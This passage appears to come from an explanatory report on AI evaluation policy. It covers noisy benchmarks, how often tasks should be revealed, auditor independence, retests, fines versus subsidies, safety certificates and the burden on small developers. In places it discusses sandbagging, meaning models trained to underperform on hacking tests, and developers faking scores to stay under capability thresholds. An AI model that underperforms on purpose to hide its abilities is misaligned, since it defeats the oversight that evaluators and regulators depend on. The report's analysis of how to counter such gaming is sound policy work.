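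A single task also gives a very noisy score. If solving it wins the $50 million contract, Harrow's model wins 58% of the time, and a much weaker model that solves 40% of tasks wins 40% of the time. This removes the notch at 60. Each extra point of ability is now worth $500,000 on average, so Harrow wouldn't spend $1 million a point to raise its score. But few governments would want to award contracts partly by chance.

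Using more tasks reduces the noise but reveals more of the list. Truong and colleagues assume that the developer sees the tasks after each round and starts with accurate beliefs about what society needs. If there are *N* tasks in all and the evaluator uses *k* of them in each of *t* rounds, the limit on society's loss grows to

4 · *B* · *kt* / (*kt* + *N*)

With 400 tasks, this guarantee becomes useless after the developer has seen about 133 of them. That takes 134 rounds if the developer sees one task per round, but only five if it sees 32 per round. An evaluator that ran the model on its own machines and never revealed the tasks should be able to keep its protection for longer.

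The evaluator can also restore protection by finding and filling gaps in its list, for example after users report failures that the test didn't predict. Truong and colleagues give a formula for the best number of tasks per round, based on how quickly the evaluator makes these corrections. With 400 tasks, a correction rate of 10% and pass-or-fail tasks at their noisiest, the formula gives only three or four tasks per round. A test that small typically has an error of 25 points or more, so it couldn't distinguish Harrow's 58 from a 60. The formula weights noise and lost protection equally, but a buyer choosing a supplier might care much more about noise.

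Truong and colleagues also ran simulations with 400 tasks based on real models' answers to a multiple-choice test. Their evaluator knew of 90 tasks, which covered four of the eight skills that mattered. A developer that knew about all eight skills came close to the best possible result under random testing, but not when the evaluator published its tasks. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and rarely updated them, which the researchers say is the default for many benchmarks. Updating often may be hard, since HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years.

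All of this assumes that the developer wants a high score. Choosing tasks at random is much less effective against sandbagging, because a developer can train its model to do worse on hacking tasks in general without knowing which ones the test will include.

### Independent testers, retests and withdrawal

Auditors in Gujarat reported pollution much more honestly under reforms that stopped factories from choosing and paying them. Brundage and colleagues want similar independence for AI auditors. They would require auditors to disclose financial ties, prevent developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and impose a waiting period on people moving between auditing and the industry. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

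They also define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they describe as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible. So for now, even an independent auditor would probably miss a model that its developer had carefully trained to underperform.

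An accurate audit can also go out of date, as AISI's first result for Mythos Preview did. Brundage and colleagues propose that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. A major new release or a serious incident would trigger another review.

If a failed retest also ends the privilege, cheating becomes less profitable even without a fine. Suppose Harrow's $50 million contract pays $10 million a year for five years, and a retest before each later year has a 20% chance of exposing a false score. A cheating developer would then expect to earn about $34 million instead of $50 million. If faking the score costs $5 million a point, the largest gap worth faking falls from 9 points to 6.

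Honest developers can fail retests too. A model with a true score of 62 has about a 30% chance of scoring below 60 on a fresh set of 100 tasks. A buyer could set a lower threshold for withdrawing a contract than for awarding it. If the withdrawal threshold were 50, this model would fail only about one time in 200, but some developers who had cheated to reach 60 would also keep their contracts.

Withdrawal can hurt customers as well, since a hospital that relies on a model may have nothing ready to replace it. Withdrawal also doesn't work for open models.

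### Audits, fines and subsidies

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) compares ways of getting companies to spend more on safety. In its theoretical model, one developer sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The firms pay for any accidents, such as bad legal advice, and both they and the developer can make accidents rarer by paying for more safety training.

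Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer may invest too little, because its safety work benefits every firm but it can't charge them for the full value. A regulator can then use three tools:

| Tool | Spending on safety | Companies' profits | Extra public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits that enforce a minimum standard | Higher, if the standard is above what companies would choose | Lower, if the standard is strict | Only the cost of running the audits |
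| Fines for accidents | Higher | Lower | None |
| Subsidies for safety work | Higher | Higher | The cost of the subsidy |

When a firm does its own safety training, the amount it buys depends on the cost of accidents divided by the price of training. In the simplest case, where doubling the training halves the cost of accidents, the amount rises with the square root of that ratio. The firm would then buy twice as much training if accidents became four times as expensive, or if the price of training fell to a quarter. Fines and subsidies can therefore have the same effect on safety, and differ mainly in who pays. Tsoy warns that strict rules could slow AI adoption or push the developer out of the market.

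The model assumes perfect enforcement, so nobody in it sandbags or fakes an audit. Subsidies look better without that assumption. A strict standard that applies only to AI models over a capability threshold makes it more expensive to be over the threshold, which gives developers more reason to hide ability, while a subsidy for the same safety work gives them less reason. Fines for accidents have a different advantage because they depend on what happens to customers, not on a test score that the developer can influence.

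But Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. A company can learn from many small fines for bad travel advice, but it can't learn that way from a single attack on a power grid, and it might go bankrupt long before paying for the damage.

### Certificates that buyers can trust

Companies would need fewer subsidies if customers paid more for safe AI. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that careful companies can't charge more for their extra work because customers can't tell which systems are safe. They cite a survey of 56 people in venture capital, in which 73% thought that companies with better responsible-AI practices would probably do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

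One proposal is an independent certificate based on what happens when people use a system, instead of only on tests before release. This would be harder to game than a benchmark, because a developer would have to produce good results for real users over time. But this evidence takes time to gather, so a new model would have none, and a clean record would be little help in estimating the risk of rare disasters.

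The survey shows that investors need better information, but it doesn't show that a certificate would provide it. TRUSTe's privacy seal came with a similar promise but attracted a disproportionate number of untrustworthy sites. The Digital Trust Council, which published the proposal, advocates certification, and several of the people behind *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that evaluate AI. Both groups could be right, but a trial with surprise checks, like the one in Gujarat, would be much more convincing than either paper.

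Brundage and colleagues also propose that governments require audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence. This would quickly create demand for auditors, but it would also make a certificate more valuable to a developer with something to hide, so the checks would have to be strict from the start.

### The cost to small developers

Almost all of these remedies have costs that don't shrink with the size of the company. An audit that costs $5 million is 0.05% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion a year, but 25% for one that earns $20 million. One reason the Pentagon suspended part of its cybersecurity certification was the cost to small suppliers.

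Small companies are also harder to deter. A developer with $10 million in assets can't pay a $100 million fine, so a 20% chance of detection gives it an expected penalty of at most $2 million. The usable range of disclosure rewards is then only $2 million wide. The regulator could ask for a deposit, but that would add to the burden on the companies least able to afford it.

Exempting small companies would create a new notch. French firms tend to stop just short of 50 employees, which suggests that some developers would also stay small enough to qualify. A small team can also make a dangerous model by adapting a powerful open one, so it would be safer to base exemptions on a model's likely capabilities than on its developer's headcount. This would still require testing, but a quick first check could clear most models and leave more extensive testing for the few that come close to the threshold.

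Governments could also pay testers from a shared fund and charge developers in proportion to revenue. At a rate of 0.1%, the large company would pay $10 million a year and the small one $20,000. Developers would no longer pay their own testers directly, which would remove one source of bias. Large developers would probably object to paying for their competitors' tests and would have the money and motive to lobby for a smaller fund and weaker tests.
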